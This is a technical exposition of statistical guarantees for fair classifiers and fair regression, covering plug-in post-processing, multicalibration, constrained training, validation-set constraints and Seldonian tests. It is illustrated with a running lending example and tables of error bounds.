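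With two outcomes, the best fair classifier can be found by trying each common approval rate, approving the people with the highest η in each group until that rate is reached, and counting the errors. The rate with the fewest errors is 57% in the example. With more outcomes there is no single ranking, so Xian and colleagues use optimal transport, which finds the best way to move one distribution onto another. Here, each person's vector of true probabilities moves to a single decision, and the best way is the one with the lowest average chance of a wrong decision, provided all groups end up with the same distribution of decisions. That average is the minimum error.

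Parity does not reduce the best achievable accuracy if η has the same distribution in every group. Equal repayment rates alone do not guarantee this. Suppose everyone in group 0 has η = 0.6, while 60% of group 1 are certain to repay and 40% are certain to default. Both groups have a 60% repayment rate, but the most accurate rule approves all of group 0 and only 60% of group 1. If the groups are the same size, the best fair rule refuses 40% of group 0 at random, which raises that group's error rate from 40% to 48%. Zhao and Gordon had shown that equal rates are sufficient when the features determine every outcome, and Xian and colleagues show that they are no longer sufficient when outcomes are noisy.

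The excess risk of a corrected classifier leaves this cost out. In the first example, it counts errors beyond 675, not beyond 615.

### Replacing η with an estimate

In practice the lender puts its trained score η̂ into the formula as if it were η, which statisticians call a plug-in method. For demographic parity, a short argument bounds the accuracy the method loses.

Let Ĝ be the gain computed with η̂ in place of η, and let ĝ be the fair rule that maximizes Ĝ. Suppose for now that the lender knows how the scores are distributed in each group, so that ĝ satisfies demographic parity exactly. The gain that the lender misses is

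G(g*) − G(ĝ) = [G(g*) − Ĝ(g*)] + [Ĝ(g*) − Ĝ(ĝ)] + [Ĝ(ĝ) − G(ĝ)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because g* is also a fair rule and ĝ has the largest Ĝ of all fair rules. The other two brackets add up to E[2(η − η̂)(g* − ĝ)]. Since g* and ĝ differ by at most 1 for any applicant, this gives

excess risk ≤ 2E|η̂ − η|.

If the score is off by 0.05 on average, the corrected classifier makes at most 10 more errors per 100 decisions than the best fair classifier. Xian and colleagues prove a general form of this bound that covers several outcomes and any permitted gap.

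The argument works because demographic parity does not depend on η. The same rules are fair whether the lender uses η or η̂, so g* is always among the candidates. A bad score can make the lender choose the wrong rule, but that rule will still be fair.

A lender with a limited calibration sample pays a second cost, because it has to estimate where the thresholds should be. Schreuder and Chzhen bound both costs for their classifiers, which may pass some cases to a human. With probability at least 1 − δ, their Proposition 5.2 bounds the excess risk by

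(3/ᾱ) E|η̂ − η| + a calibration term of order 1/√n,

where ᾱ is the share of cases that the classifier decides and n is the number of unlabelled cases per group. The bound holds on the same event as their fairness bound, so the lender does not have to divide δ between the two. It requires η to have a continuous distribution in each group.

The proposition does not cover a classifier that always decides, because it requires the share decided in each group to be below 1 − 2/n. With 1,000 unlabelled cases per group, the classifier can still decide nearly 99.8% of cases. The constants are a bigger obstacle. If the classifier decides 90% of cases in each of two groups and δ is 0.05, the calibration term is 1.46 with 1,000 cases per group, which is too large to provide any bound. The term falls to 0.14 with 100,000 cases per group and 0.05 with a million.

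Collecting more unlabelled data shrinks only the calibration term. The term with E|η̂ − η| depends on how the lender trained the score.

### Miscalibrated scores and uninformative ones

A score can be far from η for two reasons, and only one of them is easy to fix.

Suppose the lender's score equals η in group 1 but is 0.1 too low for everyone in group 0. The lender calculates thresholds of 0.57 for group 0 and 0.37 for group 1. In group 0, a score of 0.57 corresponds to a true probability of 0.67, so the lender is too strict there. It approves 48% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity, and makes 688 errors, 13 more than the best fair rule. The score's average error is 0.067, so the bound would have allowed 280 extra errors. There are far fewer because the lender misjudges only people near the thresholds, where a wrong decision adds little to the expected number of errors.

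This score is miscalibrated. A score is calibrated within a group if a share s of the group's members with score s repay. The lender can fix this with labelled data by replacing each score with the repayment rate observed at that score. In group 0 this adds 0.1 to every score, and the correction for fairness then finds the best thresholds.

Now suppose the lender scores everyone in group 0 at 0.65 and everyone in group 1 at 0.35. These are the groups' true repayment rates, so the score is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between applicants in the same group. Under demographic parity, the lender can do no better than approve everybody, which produces 945 errors. Recalibration cannot reduce that number because it cannot recover the lost information about individuals.

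Xian and colleagues show that if a score is calibrated within each group, their method finds the most accurate fair classifier derivable from it. If the score is not calibrated and there are two outcomes, the additional loss is at most twice the average distance between the score and its recalibrated version. This distance is much easier to reduce than E|η̂ − η|, because the lender has to learn a function of one number per applicant instead of all the features.

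With a limited unlabelled sample of size n, the accuracy bound relative to the best derived classifier also has a term of order √(k ln(m/δ)/(nw)) + k²/(nw), where k is the number of outcomes, m is the number of groups and w is the smallest group's share of the population. This version assumes that the score is calibrated and has a continuous distribution. The lender can ensure continuity by adding noise, which raises the error by at most the noise's average total size.

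### When the fairness constraint depends on the score

Under equal opportunity, a lender with an unlabelled calibration sample also uses η̂ to estimate the true positive rates. Errors in η̂ can then make an unfair rule look fair and exclude the best fair rule.

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) measures the effect on both promises. Its method uses one predictor for the outcome and another for membership in the groups that the fairness definition compares. For demographic parity with a group-aware classifier, the lender observes membership directly. For equal opportunity, the relevant group is "repayers in group 1", and the lender can only predict who belongs to it.

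Let ε be the average relative error of the membership predictor, and suppose that the outcome predictor is exact. Xian and Zhao show that the fairness gap is at most α + ε and that the excess risk is at most

2ε/(α + ε).

The fraction has a simple origin. A rule with a true gap of α may appear to have a gap of α + ε. To bring the apparent gap back to α, the lender can apply a constant rule, such as approving everybody, to a random share ε/(α + ε) of cases. The smaller the limit, the larger this share:

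| Permitted gap α | Bound on excess risk when ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 |

Xian and Zhao construct a population with a group-blind classifier for which the loss does grow this way, up to a constant factor. They suggest that this loss, in addition to the accuracy unavoidably lost to fairness, is one reason the accuracy of corrected classifiers often drops sharply at strict limits.

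The fairness guarantee doesn't require the membership predictor to be accurate for each individual. Xian and Zhao replace ε in the bound on the gap with a calibration error, which averages the predictor's mistakes over people with identical predictions, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. For a group-aware classifier under equal opportunity, a score calibrated within each group gives correct estimates of the true positive rates of any rule based on that score. In the earlier example of a group with misleading scores of 0.8 and 0.4, recalibration would give everyone 0.6 and remove the error.

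Accuracy is harder to guarantee. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected error of their equal opportunity classifier approaches that of the best fair classifier, or falls below it, as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow. The proof compares the classifier with an idealized one that uses the same η̂ but is built from the exact distribution of features and groups. The average distance between η̂ and η bounds the idealized classifier's excess risk, and the difference in error between the two classifiers vanishes as the unlabelled sample grows. The accuracy result therefore requires a consistent score, as their fairness result does, and Chzhen and colleagues call this the most demanding of their conditions.

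A labelled calibration sample restores the fairness guarantee, but it does nothing to bring a poor score closer to η.

### Why no score is accurate for every population

No training method can make E|η̂ − η| small for every population. The standard proof constructs a population too irregular for η to be estimated accurately from the sample.

Suppose that a lender has n labelled records and that applicants come in 4n equally common types, with the same mix of types in both groups. The types form 2n pairs, and a coin toss for each pair decides which type always repays and which always defaults. Given the results of the tosses, a classifier can approve exactly the types that repay and make no errors. It then approves half of each group and satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly.

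The lender can learn the tosses for at most n of the 2n pairs from its records. At least half of future applicants belong to the other pairs, and for these any method is wrong half the time on average. Averaged over the coin tosses, its expected error is therefore at least 25%, so at least one set of results gives an expected error that high. The best fair classifier makes no errors. The argument works for any n, so no sample size is large enough for all populations. Unlabelled data do not help, because they contain no information about the tosses.

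The accuracy guarantee of constrained ERM holds even here, because it is relative only to the best fair classifier in the class. If the class contains only income thresholds and the types are scattered across incomes, that classifier has an error near 50%.

A guarantee relative to the best fair classifier of any kind has to rule out such populations. Chzhen and colleagues list several assumptions under which a known method estimates η consistently:

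| Assumption about the population | Method that estimates η |
|---|---|
| Features follow a normal distribution for each outcome | Maximum likelihood |
| η follows a generalized linear model, such as a logistic curve | Regularized logistic regression |
| η changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between applicants | Nearest neighbours, which averages the outcomes of similar applicants |
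| η is smooth to a known degree | Local polynomial regression |

They add that random forests are consistent in various settings.

The lender cannot verify from the data that its score is close to η, because it observes only whether each person repaid. The average squared difference between score and outcome is E(η̂ − η)² + E[η(1 − η)], where the second term is the noise that even a perfect score would leave. Suppose everyone gets a score of 0.5. That score is perfect if η is 0.5 for everybody and useless if half of all applicants are certain to repay and the rest are certain to default, but the average squared difference is 0.25 in both cases. If there are so many types of applicant that no two people in the sample share one, the records would look the same as well.

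### How fast accuracy improves when η is smooth

Hou and Zhang calculate how quickly the excess risk can fall for a group-aware classifier under equal opportunity. Their result depends on three numbers:

- d, the number of features.
- β, the smoothness of η. With β = 1, η cannot change abruptly as the features change. With β = 2, its slope cannot change abruptly either.
- γ, which describes how few people lie close to the decision boundary. The share within a distance ε of it is at most a constant times ε^γ, so γ = 0 assumes nothing.

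They also assume that the features are spread roughly evenly over their range, that both groups contain enough repayers, and that the gap responds regularly to changes in the correction. Their theorem does not cover populations in which the uncorrected best classifier has a gap very close to α.

With ñ records for training the score and n for calibration, the excess risk is then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

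|λ|/√n + ñ^(−β(1 + γ)/(2β + d)).

The first term is the accuracy lost to the algorithm's safety margin, where λ is the loss per unit of gap. For a group-aware classifier, |λ| never exceeds 1. If the best unconstrained classifier is already fair enough, λ is zero and the term disappears.

The second term is the cost of learning η. Ignoring logarithms, halving it takes this many times as many training records:

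| Features d | Smoothness β | Margin γ | Exponent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1/12 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1/7 | 128 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 64 |

The example with evenly spread η has γ = 1, and it shows why a margin helps. When the score was 0.1 too low in group 0, the lender made 13 extra errors. If the score is 0.05 too low, the lender makes about three, because halving the mistake in the score halves both the number of people misjudged and the average increase in expected errors from misjudging each of them.

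Hou and Zhang prove a minimax lower bound, a limit on how well any method can do in its worst case. For every algorithm that guarantees (α, δ)-fairness across this family of populations, there is a population where the excess risk is at least a constant times N^(−β(1 + γ)/(2β + d)), with N records in total. This holds with a probability bounded away from zero when δ is small. The theorem doesn't restrict how the algorithm works, so it applies to in-processing as well as post-processing. When 2βγ ≤ d, the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can improve on the rate by more than those factors. In that range, the error from learning η shrinks no faster than the error added by the safety margin, so the fairness guarantee does not worsen the rate.

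For a group-blind classifier, λ can be as large as about 1/α, and the lender also has to learn how the features predict the group. So the excess risk can be much higher at strict limits, which agrees with Xian and Zhao's result.

### The same trade in fair regression

The same division between the two guarantees appears when a model predicts an amount, such as a salary. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, in *Fair Regression via Plug-In Estimator and Recalibration*, require the predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. Their method rounds predictions to a grid of 2L + 1 values between −M and M, where M is the largest possible amount. It then uses N unlabelled cases to adjust how often each value occurs in each group.

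The fairness bound is of order √(L/N), with a larger constant if one group is small, and does not depend on the quality of the original predictor. The bound on excess squared error has three terms: a calibration term of order L/√N, a rounding term of order 1/L, and 8M times the original predictor's average error. A finer grid (larger L) reduces the rounding term but increases the calibration term, because fewer cases fall on each value. With L = N^(1/4), both terms shrink like N^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many unlabelled cases. The term from the original predictor's error does not shrink as N grows.

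Chzhen and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees for fair regression, including one that extends the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues, needed a class of predictors with limited complexity. Their own guarantee does not, but they acknowledge that it needs an "extra mild assumption on the distribution of the observations". The true average amount, given features and group, must have a continuous distribution in each group. This assumption is mild, but it only makes the bound valid. To make the bound small, the lender also needs an accurate predictor, which requires smoothness or model assumptions like those listed above.

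Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, shows that fairness need not add to these assumptions' cost. Earlier proofs that a fair regression method was optimal each covered one specific model of the data. Fukuchi instead relates the best possible error for fair regression to the best possible error for ordinary regression, whatever the model. Up to constants, and with enough data from each group,

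ordinary error ≤ fair error ≤ ordinary error + cost of learning the adjustment.

Here the fair error is the average squared distance from the best fair predictor, for the best algorithm in its worst case. The adjustment is a function for each group that moves the ordinary predictions to a distribution shared by all groups. It takes one number and returns another, so it is often easier to learn than the ordinary predictor. When learning the adjustment adds less error than learning the predictor, the fair error matches that of ordinary regression up to a constant factor. A lender can then take an optimal ordinary method, including some deep learning methods, and obtain an optimal fair one by post-processing.

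The theorem assumes that the family of possible populations does not link the distribution of features to that of outcomes, and that it treats the groups interchangeably. It also assumes that the adjustment functions neither stretch nor compress differences between predictions by more than a fixed factor. Fukuchi requires fairness only in the limit, as the samples grow, so the result concerns accuracy and does not guarantee (α, δ)-fairness for a given sample.

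### The promises side by side

The table lists what each guarantee requires, assuming independent samples from a fixed population. For post-processing, it also assumes a group-aware classifier, a new calibration sample and no ties.

| Method | Promise | Holds for every distribution? | Needs a limited class of models? | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained ERM | Fairness | Yes | Yes | The permitted gap |
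| Constrained ERM | Accuracy | Yes | Yes | Best fair classifier in H |
| Post-processing, demographic parity or labelled calibration | Fairness | Yes | No | The permitted gap |
| Post-processing, equal opportunity or equalized odds without labels | Fairness | No, needs a calibrated or consistent score | No | The permitted gap |
| Post-processing | Accuracy | No, needs a score close to η | No | Best fair classifier of any kind |

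Much of the difference in accuracy comes from the benchmark. If constrained ERM were compared with the best fair classifier of any kind, it would also need an assumption about the population, namely that H contains a fair classifier nearly as good as that one. This assumption requires only one good decision rule in H, while the plug-in bound requires a score close to η across the whole population, including for people far from any threshold.

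Conversely, post-processing can have a distribution-free accuracy guarantee if the benchmark is low enough. Choosing thresholds on a labelled calibration sample is constrained empirical risk minimization over a small class of rules, those with one threshold per group. The lender can therefore come close to the best fair pair of thresholds for its score, whatever the population and model. But if the score is only each group's repayment rate, the best such rule under demographic parity approves everybody and makes 945 errors in 2,100 decisions, compared with 675 for the best fair classifier.

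## When the model is too restricted: failures of later correction, and combined procedures

If a score is the same for everyone in a group, the lender cannot use it to tell good risks from bad ones within that group. Woodworth and colleagues show that training can produce such a score even when the data contain everything needed for an accurate fair classifier. They give two examples, both based on the same small population.

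### A yes-or-no model that copies the group

Suppose half of all applicants would repay. The lender knows each applicant's group A and one feature X, which is 1 for a clean credit history and 0 otherwise. A matches the outcome with probability 0.9 and X matches it with probability 0.8. Given the outcome, A and X are independent. On average, 1,000 applicants divide as follows:

| Group | X | Would repay | Would default | Probability of repayment (η) |
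|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 0.03 |

The most accurate classifier approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which means everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0. It makes 100 errors and does not use X. Its equalized-odds gap is 1, the largest possible.

A correction of this classifier uses only its decision and the applicant's group, which are now the same piece of information. The lender can therefore choose only an approval probability for each group. Within each group, the true and false positive rates both equal that probability, so equalized odds requires the same probability for both groups. Every such rule makes 500 errors, whatever that probability is.

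Yet approving exactly the applicants with X = 1 satisfies equalized odds. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups (360 of 450 and 40 of 50), and the false positive rate is 20% in both (10 of 50 and 90 of 450). This rule makes 200 errors, the fewest possible for a classifier that satisfies equalized odds in this population.

The difference can be even larger. If A matches the outcome in 99% of cases and X matches it in 98%, the fair rule errs in 2% of cases and the corrected model still errs in 50%.

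The example depends on the definition of fairness. Approving by X violates demographic parity because it approves 74% of group 1 and 26% of group 0. The groups' repayment rates are 90% and 10%, so even the best classifier with equal approval rates makes about 427 errors, not many fewer than the corrected model's 500.

The lender could also have avoided the problem by hiding the group from the model during training, since the most accurate classifier based on X alone approves applicants by X. But this works only if no other feature reveals the group. If the records included a neighbourhood that matched the group exactly, the model would approve applicants by neighbourhood instead.

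### What a full score preserves

The values of η in the table differ within each group. With a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 0, the lender approves exactly the applicants with X = 1. The formula for the best equal opportunity thresholds gives a pair with the same effect, such as 0.80 and 0.11. Post-processing therefore finds the best fair classifier if the lender corrects the probabilities instead of the yes-or-no decisions.

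Whether training produces these probabilities depends on the loss it minimizes. The score with the lowest average squared loss is η itself. The score with the lowest hinge loss is +1 for everyone with η above 1/2 and −1 for everyone else, so the applicants at 0.97 and 0.69 all get the same score. Woodworth and colleagues show that the correction also fails with hinge loss. The best fair score has a hinge loss of at most 0.4, while the corrected score has a loss of 1, the same as giving everyone a score of zero.

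### When the class drops a feature

Squared loss is not enough if the hypothesis class is too small. In the second example, the lender trains a linear score w₁X + w₂A + b for the same population. Woodworth and colleagues consider two common restrictions. One lets the model use only one feature, and the other limits the sum of the absolute weights |w₁| + |w₂|, a standard way to prevent overfitting. For this population they set the limit at 0.3.

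| Restriction | Best score | Its squared loss | Best fair score | Its squared loss | Loss after correcting the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.1 + 0.8A | 0.09 | 0.2 + 0.6X | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Total weight at most 0.3 | 0.35 + 0.3A | 0.15 | 0.35 + 0.3X | 0.18 | 0.25 |

In both cases, training uses all the capacity it is allowed on A, which predicts repayment slightly better than X. The score is then constant within each group, and no choice of thresholds can recover the information in X. The corrected score is 0.5 for everybody. More calibration data would not help. Neither would recalibration, because the score in the first row already equals each group's true repayment rate.

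The linear score 0.03 + 0.28X + 0.67A reproduces all four values of η, so linearity does not cause the failure. The weights in that score add up to 0.95, but even a limit of 0.4 would in principle allow later correction to work, because training would then give X a small positive weight. Any positive weight ranks applicants with X = 1 above the others in their group, and a threshold for each group can then complete the correction.

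Woodworth and colleagues also prove that, for linear scores with no limit on the weights, later correction can produce the best fair score under their relaxed definition of fairness, which is based on covariances. The lender can calculate this score from the best ordinary linear score without seeing X. In this population, the lender multiplies the ordinary score by 2.14, adds 0.14, and subtracts 1.42 for members of group 1, which gives 0.2 + 0.6X, up to rounding.

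Woodworth and colleagues conclude from the two counterexamples that fairness has to be part of training. But the lender could instead train a score that keeps more information.

### Asking more of the score

A score equal to η would be sufficient, but no method can learn η for every population. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that a weaker property, multicalibration, is enough to compete with the best fair classifier in a given class H. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018.

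Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within many overlapping subsets of applicants, not just within each group. Let C be a collection of yes-or-no functions, each of which selects a subset. A score f̂ is α-multicalibrated with respect to C if, for every c in C,

Σᵥ P(f̂ = v, c = 1) · |v − P(Y = 1 | f̂ = v, c = 1)| ≤ α.

The sum runs over the values v that the score can take. Each term is the difference between v and the actual repayment rate of the selected applicants with that score, weighted by how common those applicants are.

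The one-feature score from the example fails this test for the function that selects applicants with X = 1. Of every 1,000 applicants, 370 have X = 1 and belong to group 1. Their score is 0.9, but 97% of them repay. Another 130 have X = 1 and belong to group 0. Their score is 0.1, but 31% of them repay. When the gap between repayment rate and score is weighted by the share of all applicants in each of these two sets, the sum is 0.054, although the score is perfectly calibrated within each group.

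Globus-Harris and colleagues give an algorithm that repairs such failures:

1. Round the scores to a grid.
2. Find a score value v and a function c for which the selected applicants' repayment rate differs from v.
3. Replace v with the observed rate, rounded to the grid, for those applicants only.
4. Repeat until no function in C reveals a large enough error.

Each change lowers the average squared loss by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to stop. In the example, with a fine grid, the algorithm would raise the score of applicants in group 0 with X = 1 from 0.1 to 0.31. The rest of group 0 would still have a score of 0.1, but only 3% of them repay, so the algorithm would lower their score to 0.03. After two similar changes in group 1, the scores would match the four values of η, and the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.1 would work again.

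In the main theorem, the score must be α-multicalibrated with respect to the groups, the classifiers in H, the intersections of the two, and a set of threshold rules. The last condition follows from the first if the groups do not overlap. The corrected classifier's error is then at most

5α + 4√α

above that of the best fair classifier in H. This is a different kind of accuracy guarantee from the plug-in bound, which requires the score to be close to η. A multicalibrated score can be far from η for individuals, provided that no classifier in H exposes the difference.

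The lender can learn such a score for any population, but only if H and the collection of groups have limited VC dimension. Accuracy therefore depends on the same complexity assumption that constrained ERM makes. The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For the bound on the extra error to fall to 0.1, α must be about 0.0006. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of records needed for the hardest populations grows like 1/α³, up to logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors and constants, α = 0.0006 would require about five billion labelled records.

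In return, the lender can use one score for many purposes. The reductions approach needs a new series of training runs for every fairness limit or definition. With a multicalibrated score, the lender only has to solve for new thresholds, using unlabelled data. Groups may also overlap, as sex and race do. Ten overlapping groups can divide the population into as many as 1,024 separate subsets, but Globus-Harris and colleagues show that the best correction depends on just ten numbers. To equalize false positive rates, the lender approves an applicant if

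f̂(x) > (1 + s) / (2 + s), where s = Σ_g λ_g (g(x) − β_g).

Here g(x) is 1 if the applicant belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, β_g is the share of all defaulters who belong to g, and λ_g is the number the lender adjusts for that group. The formula applies when 2 + s is positive, and the inequality reverses when 2 + s is negative.

The fairness guarantee is weaker than the one for thresholds chosen on labelled calibration data. Because the correction uses no labels, the lender has to rely on the score to estimate false positive rates, and those estimates depend on the multicalibration achieved during training. The theorem also multiplies each group's difference from the overall false positive rate by the population share of that group's defaulters. In the running example of 1,500 applicants, defaulters from group 0 make up about 13% of the total, so a limit of 0.05 on the weighted difference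 allows an actual difference of up to 0.375. Woodworth and colleagues pointed out this weakness in measures based on population shares.

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the correction on census data from Pennsylvania, with overlapping groups defined by sex and race. With a weighted limit of 0.01, the corrected classifier's largest violation was 0.0098 and its error was 19.9%. The score came from ordinary gradient-boosted trees, which don't guarantee multicalibration, so the experiment suggests that the correction is practical but does not test the theorem.

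### Constrained training followed by correction

Woodworth and colleagues propose using both approaches. The lender splits its labelled records into two halves and proceeds in two steps:

1. On the first half, find the classifier in H with the fewest errors among those whose equalized odds gap on that half is within a small tolerance.
2. On the second half, choose the four probabilities of a derived rule that give the fewest errors while keeping the gap on that half within a second tolerance.

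In the population where A and X predict repayment, the first step excludes the classifier that copies A because its sample gap is 1. This step returns the classifier that approves by X, which needs almost no correction.

The second step could greatly reduce the accuracy achieved by the first step, as it did with the copied group. A lemma rules this out when the first classifier is nearly fair. If a classifier has an equalized odds gap of α, some rule derived from it has a gap of zero and an error at most α higher.

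To see why, suppose the classifier does at least as well as chance in each group. By randomizing some decisions, the lender can give both groups the lower of the two true positive rates and the higher of the two false positive rates. No rate changes by more than α, so the share of wrong decisions rises by at most α.

The running example shows how loose the lemma's bound is. The single threshold of 0.5 has a gap of 0.20 and makes 265 errors, so the lemma's upper bound is 300 more errors, or 565 in total. Bringing both groups to a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% results in 450 errors, and the best derived rule makes about 407.

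For the whole procedure, Woodworth and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ error of the best fair classifier in H + C₁√((VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / (nP)),

gap ≤ C₂√(log(1/δ) / (nP)),

where n is the number of records, P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The VC dimension affects only the first bound. To get within ε of the best error and keep the gap below α, the lender therefore needs a number of records of order

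(VC(H)/ε² + 1/α²) / P.

The table shows the two parts for ε = α = 0.05 and P = 0.13, the share of defaulters from group 0 in the running example. All constants are set to 1, so only the comparison between the columns matters.

| VC dimension of H | Records for accuracy | Records for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000,000 | 3,000 |

Without the second step, the fairness requirement would grow with the VC dimension as well.

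The constants can be large. Woodworth and colleagues also analyse a test that distinguishes a perfectly fair classifier from one with a gap of at least α. The number of records it needs is of the same order, 1/(α²P), and with the proven constants it is about 310,000 when α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

The first step is the constrained ERM problem that is intractable for most interesting classes, so in practice the lender has to use an approximate method instead. The accuracy bound then no longer applies, but the fairness bound still does, because the second step treats the first classifier as fixed and makes no assumption about how the lender trained it. The lemma also remains useful, since it relates the accuracy lost in the correction to the gap that the approximate method leaves.

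### Enforcing the constraint on separate data

The correction in the two-step procedure relies on the fact that a few probabilities are enough to make any classifier satisfy equalized odds. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) extends the use of two datasets to constraints that have no simple correction.

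Cotter and colleagues modify the two-player game of the reductions approach, in which both players use the same records. They give the player who trains the model a training set and the player who sets the penalties a separate validation set. If the model violates a constraint on the validation set, the second player raises the penalty for that constraint, and the first player trains again.

The validation set influences the model only through the penalties, so the search stays small. Once the lender has fixed the training data and algorithm, each setting of the penalties produces one model. With two constraints and 1,000 values for each penalty, the procedure can produce at most a million models, however complex each one is. The bound for a finite class then applies, and it depends on the logarithm of this number, which is about 14.

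For m constraints, Cotter and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ, every constraint's true value is within

B√((m ln(10B′/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n))

of its value on n validation records. B is the width of the range of the constraint's loss for a single record, B′ bounds the absolute size of all the losses, and ε is the precision of the solution. With m = 2, B = B′ = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.10 for 1,000 records and 0.03 for 10,000.

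B is larger for rates within small groups, because the loss for each record is divided by the group's share of the population. If the constraint compares the false positive rate in group 0 of the running example with the overall rate, B is 7.5, and the bound for 10,000 validation records rises to about 0.24.

The theorem guarantees that the validation set gives a reliable measurement, but not that the procedure will satisfy the constraints there. To guarantee this too, Cotter and colleagues assume that some model in the class satisfies every constraint by a margin larger than the training set's generalization error, so the complexity of the class matters again. However, the lender can check on the validation set whether the procedure succeeded.

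The theorem also requires either a training algorithm that nearly minimizes the penalized loss or a strongly convex problem. Cotter and colleagues dropped these conditions in their experiments and tested simpler versions of the method. They compared training on all the data with splitting the data and using half the records to set the penalties. The table gives averages over 100 random splits for one version of the algorithm. The violation is the largest amount by which any constraint exceeded its limit on the test data.

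| Data | Constraint | Error, one dataset | Violation, one dataset | Error, two datasets | Violation, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | False positive rate in each of 8 groups no higher than overall | 17.3% | 0.022 | 19.9% | −0.008 |
| Business listings | Recall of at least 95% in 16 countries, and others | 22.2% | 0.073 | 22.1% | 0.072 |
| Adult | Positive rate in each of 4 groups at least 80% of the overall rate | 15.6% | 0.011 | 16.9% | 0.005 |
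| Compas | True positive rate in each of 4 groups at most 0.05 above overall | 35.3% | 0.038 | 37.8% | 0.004 |

The split reduced the violation on three of the four datasets and raised the error by one to three percentage points. It made almost no difference on the business listings, a private Google dataset with many constraints.

The Compas result shows that a constraint may do little when a flexible model overfits its training data. Cotter and colleagues deliberately used a neural network larger than the task needed. Without a constraint, its violation was 0.004 on the training data and 0.046 on the test data. Enforcing the constraint on the same training data lowered the test violation only to 0.038 and left the error unchanged. Enforcing it on separate records lowered the violation to 0.004.

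These are averages, so individual runs can exceed the limit by more. A lender who wants (α, δ)-fairness has to subtract a safety margin from the limit, as with thresholds.

### A test that may reject the classifier

The Seldonian framework makes the final step even simpler. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

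P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a(D) is the classifier that the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour. If g is the fairness gap minus α, this is (α, δ)-fairness.

Their algorithm divides the data into two parts. It trains a single candidate on the first part, taking the fairness limit into account and predicting whether the candidate will pass the coming test. It then computes an upper confidence bound on g from the second part. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it reports "no solution found".

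Because the candidate is fixed before the test, the lender needs only the bound for a single classifier, whatever the model. With 1,000 repayers per group and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the sample equal opportunity gap by 0.094. To certify a limit of 0.10, the test requires a sample gap of at most 0.006. A perfectly fair classifier that approves 90% of repayers would fail this test about 60% of the time. With 10,000 repayers per group, the sample gap may be as high as 0.07, and the same classifier would almost always pass.

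A less cautious test needs less data. With FaiREE's exact calculation, about 70 repayers per group can be enough to certify a pair of thresholds for the same limit and approval rate. Thomas and colleagues also use Student's t-test, which gives tighter bounds than Hoeffding's inequality but relies on an approximation that suits large samples. They call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

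The guarantee can hold for every distribution and sample size because the algorithm is allowed to return nothing. An algorithm that always reported "no solution found" would also satisfy it, so the guarantee is useful only if the algorithm finds accurate candidates that pass.

After a rejection, the lender may want to train another candidate and test it on the same data. The chances of failure then add up, as they did for FaiREE's candidate pairs. The lender therefore has to either fix the number of attempts in advance and divide δ among them, or collect new test data.

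Thomas and colleagues tested their classification algorithm on records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict from nine entrance exam scores whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, and the groups were defined by gender. The user could define fairness with a formula built from error rates and other statistics. The experiment covered five definitions, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, with 250 trials and δ = 0.05.

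Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably stayed within the limit under all five definitions. Two established fair-training methods, including the reductions approach, each broke the limit under at least one definition. Those methods always returned a classifier, while the Seldonian algorithms often returned none when they had little data. With enough data, they found solutions without a significant loss of accuracy.

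### Fresh data and a small final search

Constrained training and post-processing can therefore both have a class-free fairness guarantee. Whether either one does depends on which choices the lender makes after it first looks at the data used to certify the gap.

| Method | Fixed before the fresh data | Chosen with the fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained ERM on one dataset | Only the class H | Any classifier in H |
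| Thresholds for each group | The score | One threshold per group |
| Two-step procedure | A classifier from constrained training | Four probabilities |
| Constraints on a validation set | The model that each setting of the penalties produces | One penalty per constraint |
| Seldonian test | One candidate | Whether to use it |

In the last four rows, the final search is so small that the sample gap is close to the population gap for every option at once. The model's complexity therefore does not enter the bound, even if the model was trained under a fairness constraint. In the first row, the final search covers the whole class, so the bound must grow with the complexity of the class.

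This argument holds only if the data are fresh and the search is small. If the lender chooses thresholds on the training records, the search is small, but the scores don't behave like those of new applicants. Running constrained ERM on a new dataset uses fresh data, but the search is as large as before.

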